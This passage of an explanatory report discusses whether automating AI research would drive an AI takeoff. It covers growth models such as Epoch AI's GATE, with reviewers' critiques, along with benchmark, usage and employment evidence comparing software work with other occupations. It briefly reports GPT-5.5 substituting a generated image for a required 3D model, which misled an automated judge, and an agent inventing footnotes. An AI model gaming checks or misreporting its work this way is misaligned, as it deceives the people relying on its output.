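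The article combines three independent claims: AI will automate research no earlier than most other work, automating research will add less to the economy than automating everything else, and research automation will not drive the takeoff. Each premise mainly supports one of them.

| Premise | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| R&D explains about 20% of past productivity growth | Value | When AI will be able to do research, and whether AI research is typical |
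| Companies capture only part of the gains from R&D | Value to the companies that use AI, and so where they use it | Benefits to everyone else, and AI companies' work on their own models |
| Researchers need agency, multimodal skill and long context | Order | How much AI speeds up research before it can replace researchers |
| Research needs experiments as well as labour | What drives the takeoff | How far extra labour can make up for a shortage of experiments |

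The claim about value is the easiest to defend but the least informative about takeoff. On Davidson's figures, AI software research accounts for such a small share of the world's labour costs that replacing everyone who does it would reduce those costs very little. But suppose automated researchers built an AI that could do everyone else's job five years before human researchers would have. Nearly all the extra output would appear in growth statistics as the result of broad automation, even though automated research had determined when that automation happened.

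The order in which AI automates research and the wider economy doesn't determine which of them drives the takeoff. Good's intelligence explosion, for example, starts with machine design even though machines have already surpassed people at everything else. Conversely, AI could automate research first but make little difference to the takeoff because there are too few chips for experiments.

### Replies and answers

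The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On not feeling the AGI* that the 20% figure covers only formal R&D, but people also find better ways of doing things outside laboratories, and AI would help with that too. The figure may also miss how discoveries build on one another. Mowshowitz adds that broad automation is possible only because of AI R&D, so it is hard to credit the gains to either one alone. He is willing to grant that AI will automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it fully automates research, but he expects the two to happen close together.

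Barnett responds to such criticism by arguing that technological progress depends on much more than formal R&D. Researchers need infrastructure, tools and supporting workers, and new technology has to spread after someone invents it. He takes the thesis to be that automating R&D alone would raise output by much less than automating labour in general. This makes the claim about value more precise, but doesn't address the objection that AI research could determine when broad automation arrives.

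A more fundamental objection is that average past returns to R&D are a poor guide to research that improves its own workforce. A new drug doesn't create more drug researchers, but a better algorithm lets the same chips run more AI researchers. In *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) put r, their measure of the returns to research, at 0.32 for the whole economy, between about 0.8 and 1.3 for software, and 5 for computer hardware. AI research therefore runs into diminishing returns much more slowly than the average.

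Davidson and colleagues put these values into a growth model in which AI can automate each kind of work separately. Growth becomes explosive if

0.5 × f(general research) + f(output) + f(software research) + 5 × f(hardware research) > 1

where each f is the share of that work that AI does. Automating all software research and nothing else only just reaches the threshold, and so does automating all production of goods and services. Automating a fifth of hardware research is enough, and so is automating a little over 13% of all four. Erdil and Barnett hardly discuss this hardware loop, which may be their article's largest gap, although it also needs factories to make the new chips.

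The condition shows that adding an economy to a model of AI research can make explosive growth easier to reach, since partial automation of several kinds of work can produce it even when partial automation of software research can't. It doesn't refute the argument about experiments, because it uses the Cobb-Douglas form, which has no ceiling, and it shows whether growth eventually explodes, not how soon.

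*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), an earlier paper by Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, describes another, more general way that broad automation can produce explosive growth. In standard growth models, doubling the number of workers and machines doubles output, and the larger workforce also has more ideas, so output more than doubles in the long run. An economy can use its extra output to buy more AI workers, which it can't do with people, so each round of investment pays for a larger one. This version of the argument relies on R&D-based growth models, so research still plays a part. Erdil and Besiroglu also find that explosive growth could occur without these increasing returns if AI labour grows fast enough.

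### How GATE maps compute to tasks

Epoch AI's model *GATE*, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, simulates this kind of takeoff. Erdil started the project and Barnett contributed to it, so its results are not independent support for their article.

GATE has a single list of tasks, which covers both cognitive and physical work. At the start, in 2025, AI does about 10% of them, a figure Epoch AI chose to match the share of world output then spent on running computers. This share stays the same until effective compute reaches a threshold, C₀, and then rises in a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

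share of tasks = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C − log C₀) / (log T − log C₀)

C is the effective compute of the largest training run, adjusted for the extra computing power that AI can use while running. T is the amount needed for full automation, and C₀ is the amount at which AI can do 10% of tasks. By default, T is 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP and C₀ is about 10³⁰·⁵ FLOP, so each tenfold increase from C₀ to T automates another 15% of tasks. At 10³³·⁵ FLOP, AI can do 55%.

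Letting AI run for longer can make up for as much as a 300-fold shortfall in training, but an AI with a tenth of the training a task needs takes 100 times as much computing power to run. Harder tasks also take more computing power even without a shortfall. Doing a year of one worker's labour takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP for the easiest task and 10²⁴ for the hardest. At the start of the simulation, the world has 10²⁸ FLOP a year for running AI, enough for only about 10,000 AI workers on the hardest task. The world has 3.6 billion human workers, so replacing a large share of them takes a huge number of chips.

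### How GATE chooses investment

In the Full Takeoff Model, Davidson sets the growth of human investment in advance. In GATE, a "social planner" chooses it. This imaginary decision-maker divides each year's output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research, and divides effective compute between training AI and running it. The planner aims to give a representative household the best lifetime consumption, with future consumption discounted at 5% a year.

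By default, the planner knows exactly how much automation each investment will bring, so the best plan is to cut consumption at once and build chips years before AI can do most jobs. The main restraint is the cost of building quickly. With the default settings, bottlenecks nearly quadruple the cost of adding chips at a rate of half the existing stock per year, and raise it tenfold at a rate equal to the whole stock.

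### How GATE treats AI research

Research labour has no automation curve in GATE. Both hardware and software improve in response to the money spent on research, whoever does the work. With the default values, the equation for software is roughly

yearly growth in software efficiency = constant × (research spending)^0.14 × (software efficiency)^−0.11

Efficiency starts at 1, and the constant makes it grow 70% a year with the initial budget of $5 billion. Because the exponent on spending is small, raising the budget a thousandfold, to $5 trillion a year, makes software improve only about 2.6 times as fast. Progress also slows as efficiency approaches a limit of 10,000 times its starting level. At 100 times, halfway to the limit on a logarithmic scale, the limit alone halves the growth rate.

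*GATE* measures research input by spending, which it says avoids tracking human and AI researchers separately and suits both human and automated research. But the equation wouldn't change if AI made research a hundred times cheaper, even though each dollar would then buy far more of it. A footnote acknowledges that this version of the model doesn't allow AI to automate research. Better AI can speed up software progress only by making the world richer, which increases research budgets.

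GATE can't show whether AI automates research before other work, because its tasks aren't labeled as research or any other kind of work. Epoch AI says that the model doesn't specify which kinds are automated first. AI also takes over the tasks in a fixed order, so economic incentives can change when a task is automated but not which one comes next.

### What GATE predicts

*GATE*, a model Epoch AI released in March 2025, suggested that investment in computing power could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time. It also suggested that world economic growth, which has recently averaged about 3% a year, would be 2 to 20 times as fast while AI was automating the economy.

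Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, examined the results in more detail. With the default settings, growth could exceed 20% a year once AI had automated only 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it had automated somewhere between 50% and 70%. They had expected bottlenecks between tasks to hold growth back more.

GATE's default rho of −0.65 explains much of this. If AI can already supply abundant labour for 10% of tasks, extending that to 30% and moving people to the remaining tasks can raise the effective labour supply about 1.9-fold. Labour has an exponent of 0.65 in the production function, so output rises by about 50% even with no new capital. Spread over two years, that is more than 20% a year. The result depends on the speed of automation, which is very high because the planner invests enormous amounts.

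The model has three optional settings that slow growth. One makes research investment less effective, because developers don't capture all the benefits. Another makes investors think there is a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks. A third stops workers who lose a task from moving to another. With all three switched on, growth still reaches 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, about as fast as the fastest-growing East Asian economies of the 20th century. Growth passes 30% a year only around full automation.

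Some of GATE's default results are wrong as forecasts. The model's planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output, and the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call that growth extremely unlikely and can't fully explain why the model's investment is so far above the real figure. Making research investment less effective barely changes the total invested, probably because most of the money goes into chips. Adding investor uncertainty lowers the total to about 15% of output. Epoch AI recommends using GATE to study how the parts of a takeoff interact, not to predict particular numbers.

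### What reviewers said

In the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance of GATE's 2027 growth figure at about one in a thousand. They regard the curve from compute to automation as arbitrary, although the rest of the model depends on it. They also object that GATE uses the same elasticity of substitution for every pair of tasks, so trimming a hedge can replace driving a bus as well as it can replace any other task. Fradkin gives the podcast's transcript as an example of automation with little effect on productivity. AI now produces it, but without AI the podcast would probably not have one.

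An economist whose review Epoch AI published was much more favourable, and recommended the paper for a leading economics journal. The reviewer particularly liked the distinction between better software, which improves every existing chip, and better hardware, which improves only new ones. The main criticism was that the paper holds rho constant. An AI that makes experienced workers more valuable at first may later replace them, and one value of rho can't describe both situations.

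A reader of *On not feeling the AGI* objects that GATE has only one consumer good. In reality, a Baumol effect would shift spending towards products that AI has barely improved and slow overall growth. GATE captures part of this effect, because tasks that only people can do hold back output. But it assumes that AI can do physical work without robots, which makes its growth rates too high. It also leaves out AI's effect on research into anything except chips and algorithms, which pushes those rates down.

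In a review for Epoch AI, Greenblatt criticised GATE for predicting too slow a takeoff. Even its 95th-percentile scenario was much slower than the takeoff he considered most likely. He credited GATE with explaining better than earlier models how AI revenue pays for more chip factories. But he thought its assumptions about research amounted to ignoring AI that is faster or better than people. He also noted that GATE doesn't track the computing power used for research experiments, which he believed was more than companies used for training AI or for running it for useful work.

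### Which loop each model favours

The disagreement between the reviewers comes partly from GATE's structure. The model contains the investment loop but not the software loop, because AI does no research in the model. Potlogea and Ho say that a software intelligence explosion, as people usually describe it, is impossible in GATE. Software could become hundreds of times as efficient within a year only if the whole economy grew at an absurd rate, such as more than 1,000% a year.

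The AI Futures Model and Kwa's model have the opposite bias because they have no economy pool. If GATE shows economic growth driving the takeoff and these models show software driving it, that is largely because of what the modellers included in each.

A fair test needs a model with both feedback loops and separate automation curves for research and other work. The Full Takeoff Model and the model behind Davidson and colleagues' explosion condition both have this structure, but the results of both depend on uncertain estimates of the returns to research and of how easily one input can replace another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also has a version with economic feedback loops, but it leaves to future work an estimate of when acceleration would sustain itself in that version.

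## Evidence on software work compared with other occupations

Most benchmarks and labour statistics have no separate category for AI research, so the nearest comparison is between software work and other occupations. Software work is only a partial proxy for AI research because it includes the coding that takes up much of a researcher's time but involves little research taste. Still, if AI were automating software no faster than other office work, the case for a research-first takeoff would be much weaker.

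How well AI can do a job and how much workers use it are separate questions. AI might be equally good at writing code and drafting contracts while programmers use it far more than lawyers do. The two automation curves would then be close together, and software's lead would come from a shorter deployment lag.

### Time horizons outside software

METR bases its time horizon estimates mainly on software tasks. The time horizon here is the length of task that AI completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the measure to nine existing benchmarks, using AI models' scores and the time each task takes people. METR's own software tasks, programming contests, mathematics contests and science questions all gave horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. The software tasks fell in the middle of this group,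 so coding was not ahead of other well-defined intellectual work.

The large gap was between this group and visual computer use, in which AI operates ordinary programs and websites. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. If AI had a five-hour horizon for software, its horizon for computer use would be only three to seven and a half minutes. Trouble using the mouse may explain part of the gap, since the paper introducing OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, traced 75% of failures to inaccurate clicks. But AI also did badly on the other benchmark, WebArena, where it can read a web page's underlying structure instead of looking at the screen.

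A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, computer use was therefore about two years behind software, which is also METR's estimate. It was improving about as fast as software, so the gap in years was roughly constant. Tesla's driving system improved more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year compared with about three for software. If both trends continued, the ratio of the software horizon to the driving horizon would grow about fivefold every year.

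METR warns that each of these results is noisy. Many of the benchmarks have no recorded human times, so METR had to estimate them. The benchmarks also leave out most of what managers and nurses do, the two most common highly paid occupations in the US. Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on. The gap in AI performance between coding and nursing could be much larger than the gap between any two benchmarks.

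Even the software figure has a wide margin of error. METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon is closer to what a new hire or outside contractor could do in that time than to what an experienced employee could. An AI with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what a programmer who has spent years on the same system does in a day.

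### Office tasks in 44 occupations

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval covers a wider range of office work. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which Epoch AI describes as the highest-earning, predominantly digital jobs in several large sectors of the US economy. Each task requires a finished piece of work, such as a spreadsheet or presentation. An expert in the field compares the AI's version with a human professional's without knowing which is which.

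Software did not stand out in the first results from *GDPval* (2025). The strongest models came close to parity with human experts in government, retail trade and wholesale trade, while every model had a low win rate in some other sectors. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* attributes the differences between professions to the form of the work, with AI doing best on discrete, well-defined projects that came with all the necessary context. Both a shop manager's staffing plan and a piece of code can fit that description.

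Scores have risen a lot since then, but they have become harder to interpret. The AI data company Mercor tested models on the public GDPval tasks and on its own extended version. Claude Opus 5 scored 85.6% on the public tasks and 62.9% on the extended version, while Grok 4.6 scored 86.0% and 61.8%. Developers may have tuned their models to the public tasks, or Mercor's tasks may be harder. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, which includes models released up to November 2026, the top three models score around 1,860, within ten points of one another. These scores are Elo ratings, which rank models against each other, so they don't show in which occupations AI performs best.

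A more recent Stanford-led study, *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), tested GLM 5.2, a model the team could run on its own hardware, on 220 public GDPval tasks from 44 occupations, sorted into 13 groups. The model matched or beat the human expert most often in personal care and service, which includes concierge work such as planning travel itineraries. Engineering tasks such as computer-aided design were worth the most per task after subtracting the cost of running the AI, about 10% more than software tasks such as building websites. Software ranked first only in value per unit of energy.

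With only five tasks per occupation, these rankings are rough. The judge was also an AI model, and it agreed with human experts in just 23 of the 32 comparisons that Zeinali and colleagues checked. But the success rates did not show a large lead for software, and they at least should have if there was one.

In the same experiment, human experts finished about 23% sooner when they could use AI, and GLM 5.2 matched or beat their work only about half as often as it did the work of experts without AI. In any occupation, a model that matches an unaided professional may therefore still be well short of replacing one who already uses AI.

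### Written tasks across the whole economy

The broadest comparison is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies automation. They started with the O*NET occupation database and kept tasks on which a language model could save people at least 10% of their time. They turned 6,648 of these into about 12,000 written assignments and gave each one to 5 of 41 language models. People with experience of the job then rated each answer from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager could use it without changes.

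Across all models and tasks, 60% of the answers reached 7. Computer and mathematical work was slightly below this average.

| Job family | Answers usable without changes | Average time the task takes people (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 |
| Construction and extraction | 68.4% | 12.1 |
| Personal care and service | 65.5% | 2.9 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 |
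| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 |

The high figure for construction covers only the parts of the job that people can do in writing, which may be the easy parts. It doesn't show that AI can build houses.

Software also had some of the longest tasks, and its success rate fell as tasks got longer. Based on the study's estimate of that effect, shortening the average software task from 20 hours to the 3 hours typical of office support would raise software's success rate from 56% to about 61%. Task length therefore explains roughly two thirds of the gap between software and office support, and software would still have the lower success rate after correcting for it.

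The test probably understates what AI can do in software. Mertens and colleagues put all the information for each task in the prompt and told the models to answer in no more than 700 words. A model couldn't open files, run a program or fix its mistakes after seeing an error message. Coding agents get much of their advantage from doing these things. The results also average over older and smaller models, including some from 2023.

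The results are better evidence about how AI improved over time and across jobs. The success rate on tasks that take people about 1.5 hours rose from 60% to over 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. Newer models improved by similar amounts in most job families, so progress, at least on written tasks, was not limited to software.

Task length also affected success much less in the MIT data than in METR's tests. A tenfold increase in length would lower a 60% success rate to about 53% in the MIT data, but to about 34% in METR's. METR's focus on software doesn't explain the difference, because success on the MIT study's computer and mathematical tasks fell only slightly faster with length than average. Mertens and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that METR's tasks usually have one correct result, such as finding a particular bug, while their own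 are more open-ended. If so, a time horizon measured on software can't simply be applied to other work.

### Whole projects and ordinary computer programs

AI does much worse when it has to deliver a complete piece of commissioned work. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects from the freelance market, in areas such as architecture, video animation, data analysis and software development. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, an average of at least 25 hours each. A project counts as automated only if human judges find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

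The best agent automated 2.5% of the projects when the index came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that, less than a year later, Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The agents had up to 24 hours for each project and a full desktop with over 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised each draft so that the first could improve it.

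Fable 5 scored 78.6% on the public GDPval tasks in Mercor's test. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index measure different things, but the large gap between the scores shows how much performance depends on the kind of task. In GDPval, the AI receives its source files and a clear request, and usually produces a document. In the Remote Labor Index, it may have to build a 3D model of a ring, render it in two colours of gold and notice that the prongs look wrong.

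The index mixes software with other freelance work, so its overall score can't show how far ahead software is. In examples from the Center for AI Safety, current models take minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. Across the index, success doesn't fall as projects get longer, so the Center rejected the time horizon as a measure for this kind of work.

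AI also has trouble judging such projects. The Center built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models, but it overrated newer ones, reporting a 17.9% success rate for GPT-5.5 when human judges had found 6.3%. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom instead of rendering its own crude 3D model. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and look around, which takes computer skills that AI agents lack. In coding, by contrast, a test program can often find faults without visual inspection.

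Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a small experiment comparing software work with other tasks in one person's job. In February 2026, a staff writer gave AI agents three real tasks. The first was to rebuild the interactive website for the GATE model. Claude Code produced a working site, but many of its predictions were wrong. The second was to write an article from supplied data. After two rounds of comments, the draft still had so many small errors that the writer preferred to start again. The third was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes a person about two hours. One agent struggled to copy the text at all, and another invented the footnotes.

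The writer gave even odds that AI would be able to do the website by around late 2027, the copying by mid-2028 and the article by late 2028 or early 2029. These are one person's guesses about three tasks, but they imply that within a single office job, AI would manage the software task only about six months to a year and a half before the other two. Software's lead over physical work is likely to be much longer.

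All of these tests leave out much of what people do at work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third benchmark, and concluded that even very high scores would not show that AI could take over whole digital professions, because the tasks are too well-defined and self-contained. A real project may begin with a client who doesn't know what they want. This limitation applies to programmers as much as to designers, so it lowers the estimate of AI's ability in every occupation but doesn't show in which one AI is most capable.

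### Who uses AI for work

The software lead is much larger in actual use. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude models, matches conversations to the occupations that normally involve such work. The June 2026 edition attributes roughly 30% of Claude use to computer and mathematical tasks, although these occupations account for 4% of US jobs (Anthropic, 2026). Management tasks make up 4% of sessions, while management occupations account for 7% of jobs. Relative to its share of employment, software work therefore gets about 13 times as much use as management.

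These figures describe tasks, not the occupations of the people doing them. Managers made up 23% of respondents to an accompanying user survey, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic infers that managers use Claude for other tasks. Some may be writing code, in which case part of the 30% comes from people who aren't programmers.

Selection bias is a bigger problem, because the Index covers only people who chose Claude. Anthropic sells a popular coding tool, Claude Code, so its customers probably include an unusually high share of programmers. In ordinary chats and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, only about a sixth of conversations produce code or other technical work, similar to the shares that produce explanations (17%) and documents (15%).

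Software's lead over other occupations may come partly from better products. Anthropic rated how many decisions users left to Claude on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork. The difference was larger for some kinds of writing. Producing a blog post typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but a single human prompt in Claude Code. The products often used different models too, but a gap remained between sessions that used the same model. Other occupations might therefore catch up partly by getting tools like those programmers already have.

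Companies have a strong incentive to build tools for programmers first. Epoch AI notes that the US has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000, compared with around 350,000 writing jobs at about $70,000. Measured by jobs times median pay, the software market is roughly nine times as large as the writing market.

Coding's share of use on a single product is a poor guide to whether software work's lead over other occupations is growing. The Decoder reports that coding made up 35% of use on the Claude website in February 2026 but was moving to the API, the service through which other programs use the model. The ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of traffic in three months. Coding could therefore shrink as a share of website traffic while people did more of it elsewhere. The share of GitHub projects with activity by coding agents more than doubled after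 late 2025, and Claude Code users used the tool for an average of 20 hours a week, according to Anthropic.

Claude users outside software expect about as much progress from AI as those in software. In the June Index survey, about 9,700 regular users estimated what share of their tasks AI could do now and what share it would do in a year. People in occupations that already used Claude heavily gave higher figures for both, but the expected increase was about the same across occupations, including software engineering and construction management. Because all the respondents use Claude regularly, the construction managers among them are probably not typical of their trade.

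### Adoption across firms

The US Census Bureau avoids this kind of selection by surveying businesses in general. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the Bureau's latest figures, which it takes from Goldman Sachs. They show that 25.0% of establishments use AI, compared with more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. (Official statistics count many software companies as publishers.) Another 28.2% of establishments expect to use AI within six months.

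The survey measures how many firms use AI, not how much work AI does for them. A law office where one person uses a chatbot to tidy up emails counts the same as a software company whose agents write most of its code. The difference in automated work could therefore be much larger than the difference in adoption. Consistent figures also go back only to November 2025, when the Census Bureau broadened its question to include AI use in any business function.

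The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, an AI-assisted news summary of a Census working paper, reports that two thirds of firms that adopted AI used it mainly to help people with their tasks, and that only 2% reported job cuts because of it. This doesn't rule out automation in Davidson's sense, because a firm can give some tasks to AI and move its staff to other work, as happens to every worker in the Full Takeoff Model.

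### Employment and hiring

If AI were replacing programmers well before other workers, employment in software might show it. The best-known evidence comes from the payroll company ADP, whose records cover millions of US workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used these records to compare occupations that AI could affect a lot with ones it could affect less. In an early example of the pattern they found, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by 20% between October 2022 and July 2025, according to a newsletter by Sivan that quotes the study.

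The three economists updated the study in August 2026 and summarised it in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Relative to the less exposed occupations, young people's employment in the most exposed ones was therefore down about 19% (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81), compared with 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them.

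The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations, so whatever causes it also affects young workers outside software. The falls are largest in occupations where people hand tasks over to AI rather than work alongside it, and in those that rely on knowledge learned from books or written procedures. Entry-level coding and many other entry-level office jobs depend heavily on such knowledge.

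Critics objected as soon as the first version appeared (Fortune, 2026). One rival explanation is that higher interest rates, not AI, caused the fall in hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates affect overall employment but don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more in occupations exposed to AI. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked.

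The gap shrinks when the economists account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, although they say Census Bureau administrative records show a broadly similar pattern by age and industry. They describe the results as an early warning, not proof that AI is the cause.

Another explanation is the general state of the job market, which Lichtenberg (2026) describes as "low-hire, low-fire" in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*. When employers hire and dismiss few people, first-time job seekers do worst, whatever the reason. A general shortage of openings wouldn't by itself explain why young people in exposed occupations do worse than other young people, but employers may have cut back most in the occupations that had grown fastest. Even Anthropic has been hiring a smaller share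 of junior technical staff, as Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*.

In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study by the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) used the Anthropic Economic Index to identify occupations that use AI heavily and followed 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. After 2023, they found weaker real wage growth in the high-use occupations but no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, by contrast, found changes in employment but little change in base pay. Both results could be right, since a fall in hiring of people under 26 may not show up in an average over all ages. But Apollo found the largest wage effects among service workers and none among top earners, which would be surprising if AI were mainly displacing well-paid programmers.

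Layoffs aren't clearly concentrated in software either. Goldman Sachs finds weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs, according to Lichtenberg. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 planned job cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October, although nothing suggests that AI became less capable in between. These counts include only cuts that companies attributed to AI, so they miss vacancies that were never filled. The age pattern is also different among people who have already lost their jobs, with those aged 35 and over hit hardest, Lichtenberg reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026).

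### How large and how steady the software lead is

The table combines evidence on what AI can do with evidence on what people use it for. The figures come from different models and dates, so only large differences between rows are informative.

| Kind of work | Tested capability | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Software and computing | Time horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, with a wide margin of error; 56% of written tasks done without changes | About 30% of Claude use and 4% of US jobs; more than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI |
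| Management | 56% of written tasks done without changes | 4% of Claude sessions and 7% of US jobs |
| Operating ordinary programs by sight | Time horizon 40 to 100 times shorter than for software in 2025 | No separate figures |
| Complete freelance projects, including design, architecture and some software | 15.8% as good as a professional's | Weaker employment in graphic design, though not necessarily because of AI |
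| Construction and transport | 66–68% of the written parts done without changes; self-driving improved about a fifth as fast as software | A smaller share of Claude use than of jobs |

The size of AI's capability lead in software depends on the kind of work it is compared with. Software has little or no measurable lead over other short, self-contained written tasks. In 2025 it was about two years ahead of visual computer use, and its lead over driving was growing. The tests provide too little evidence about nursing, teaching or managing people to estimate those gaps. Software also has a large lead in AI use by every measure, ranging from more than twice the adoption rate among firms to a share of Claude users more than seven times its share of jobs.

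How long software work stays ahead of other occupations depends on why it is ahead. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) contrasts the views of the economists Daron Acemoglu and Anton Korinek. Acemoglu divides tasks into easy ones, which have a clear measure of success and a simple path to it, and hard ones, such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a class. Much of coding is easy in this sense, and Acemoglu expects AI to make little progress on the hard tasks for the foreseeable future. Korinek thinks difficulty varies continuously and AI is gradually becoming able to do harder tasks, which would make software's lead temporary.

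For work done on a computer, the evidence so far favours Korinek's view. AI's performance on written tasks improved together across most job families, its computer use was improving as fast as its software work, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in less than a year. Physical work is closer to Acemoglu's view, at least judging by the slow progress of self-driving.

Software work's lead in AI use looks steadier, because it also depends on tools, habits and how easily people can check the results. More than a quarter of US establishments expect to be using AI within six months, but they could still hand over far less of their work to it than software companies do.

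As in the worked example, faster AI progress would shorten a two-year lead in capability. If effective compute grew twice as fast, other computer-based work would trail software by one year instead of two.

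## How much of AI research itself has been automated

AI now writes most of the new code at Google and Anthropic, but coding is only one part of AI research. Researchers also decide what to test, allocate computing time, monitor training runs and interpret the results. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) notes that some observers see AI's growing role in companies' research as evidence that full automation is on the way. The strength of that evidence depends on what is growing, because people use "automation" to mean four different quantities.

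| Quantity | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | AI's part of all new code | AI may write a lot of code that nobody would have paid a person to write |
| Share of research tasks automated | Tasks AI does without people, weighted by their importance to research | A task that AI only helps with may count as automated |
| Gain in labour productivity | How much more work a researcher gets done in an hour | People are bad at judging how long a task would have taken without AI |
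| Gain in the pace of AI progress | How fast models improve compared with the earlier trend | More chips or more staff can also raise the pace |

AI can write a large share of the code while speeding up research progress only slightly. Suppose AI writes 80% of the code at a company where researchers used to spend 16 hours of a 40-hour week on coding. They still have to specify and check the work, so coding now takes them 6.4 hours, and the old week's work takes 30.4 hours. Labour productivity has risen about 1.3-fold, though AI may not have fully automated a single task. Progress speeds up by less because experiments also need computing power. With an exponent of 0.2 on labour, which is typical of Kwa's model, progress speeds up by about 6%.

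### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

Measuring the share of AI research tasks that have been automated requires a list of those tasks. The O*NET database is too vague for this. Its closest match to an AI company's researcher has 15 tasks, the first of which is to analyse problems in order to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Epoch AI, 2026) proposes a more detailed list, with over sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. One category, for example, covers monitoring training runs, keeping large computing clusters healthy and keeping the service stable for users.

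Epoch AI split a task in two if AI would plausibly automate the parts at very different times. It went into the most detail on decisions that need research taste, such as whether to scale up a particular training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to make them. It then rated how far current AI automates each task.

| Rating | How people and AI share the task |
|---|---|
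| 0 | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | AI is occasionally handy, for example for looking something up, but the work doesn't change |
| 2 | AI speeds up parts of the task, while people drive and review everything |
| 3 | AI does large chunks under close direction, while people make the decisions and join the pieces together |
| 4 | AI does most of the task from a broad request, while people supervise, correct and approve |
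| 5 | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Only the top of this scale matches Davidson's definition of automation, in which AI replaces everyone who does the task. A company could go from a rating of 1 to 3 on every task, with AI involved in everything its researchers do, and still need a person for each task.

The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgements, which it calls quite subjective. The tasks are also unweighted, so an average rating would count monitoring a training run as much as choosing the company's next research direction, and would not show how much of the research pool AI has automated.

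A list based on how people work may also become outdated. Researchers write memos to share findings, but AI systems may share results in other ways, so memo-writing may never need to be automated. Epoch AI also acknowledges that future AI might make progress in ways that look nothing like today's research, and the list would then miss most of what mattered.

The AI researchers Epoch AI interviewed in 2024 generally expected engineering work, such as coding and debugging, to be automated first. AI companies' own figures since then fit that expectation.

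### How far faster coding can speed up research

The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that can run in parallel. The same limit, now called Amdahl's law, applies to a researcher's week:

speedup = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Here p is the share of the researcher's time that coding used to take, and s is how many times faster coding has become. If coding took half the researcher's time and becomes instant, the other half remains, so research labour goes at most twice as fast. If coding took 80% of the time, the limit is five times as fast.

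| Share of time spent coding | Coding 2 times as fast | Coding 10 times as fast | Coding instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
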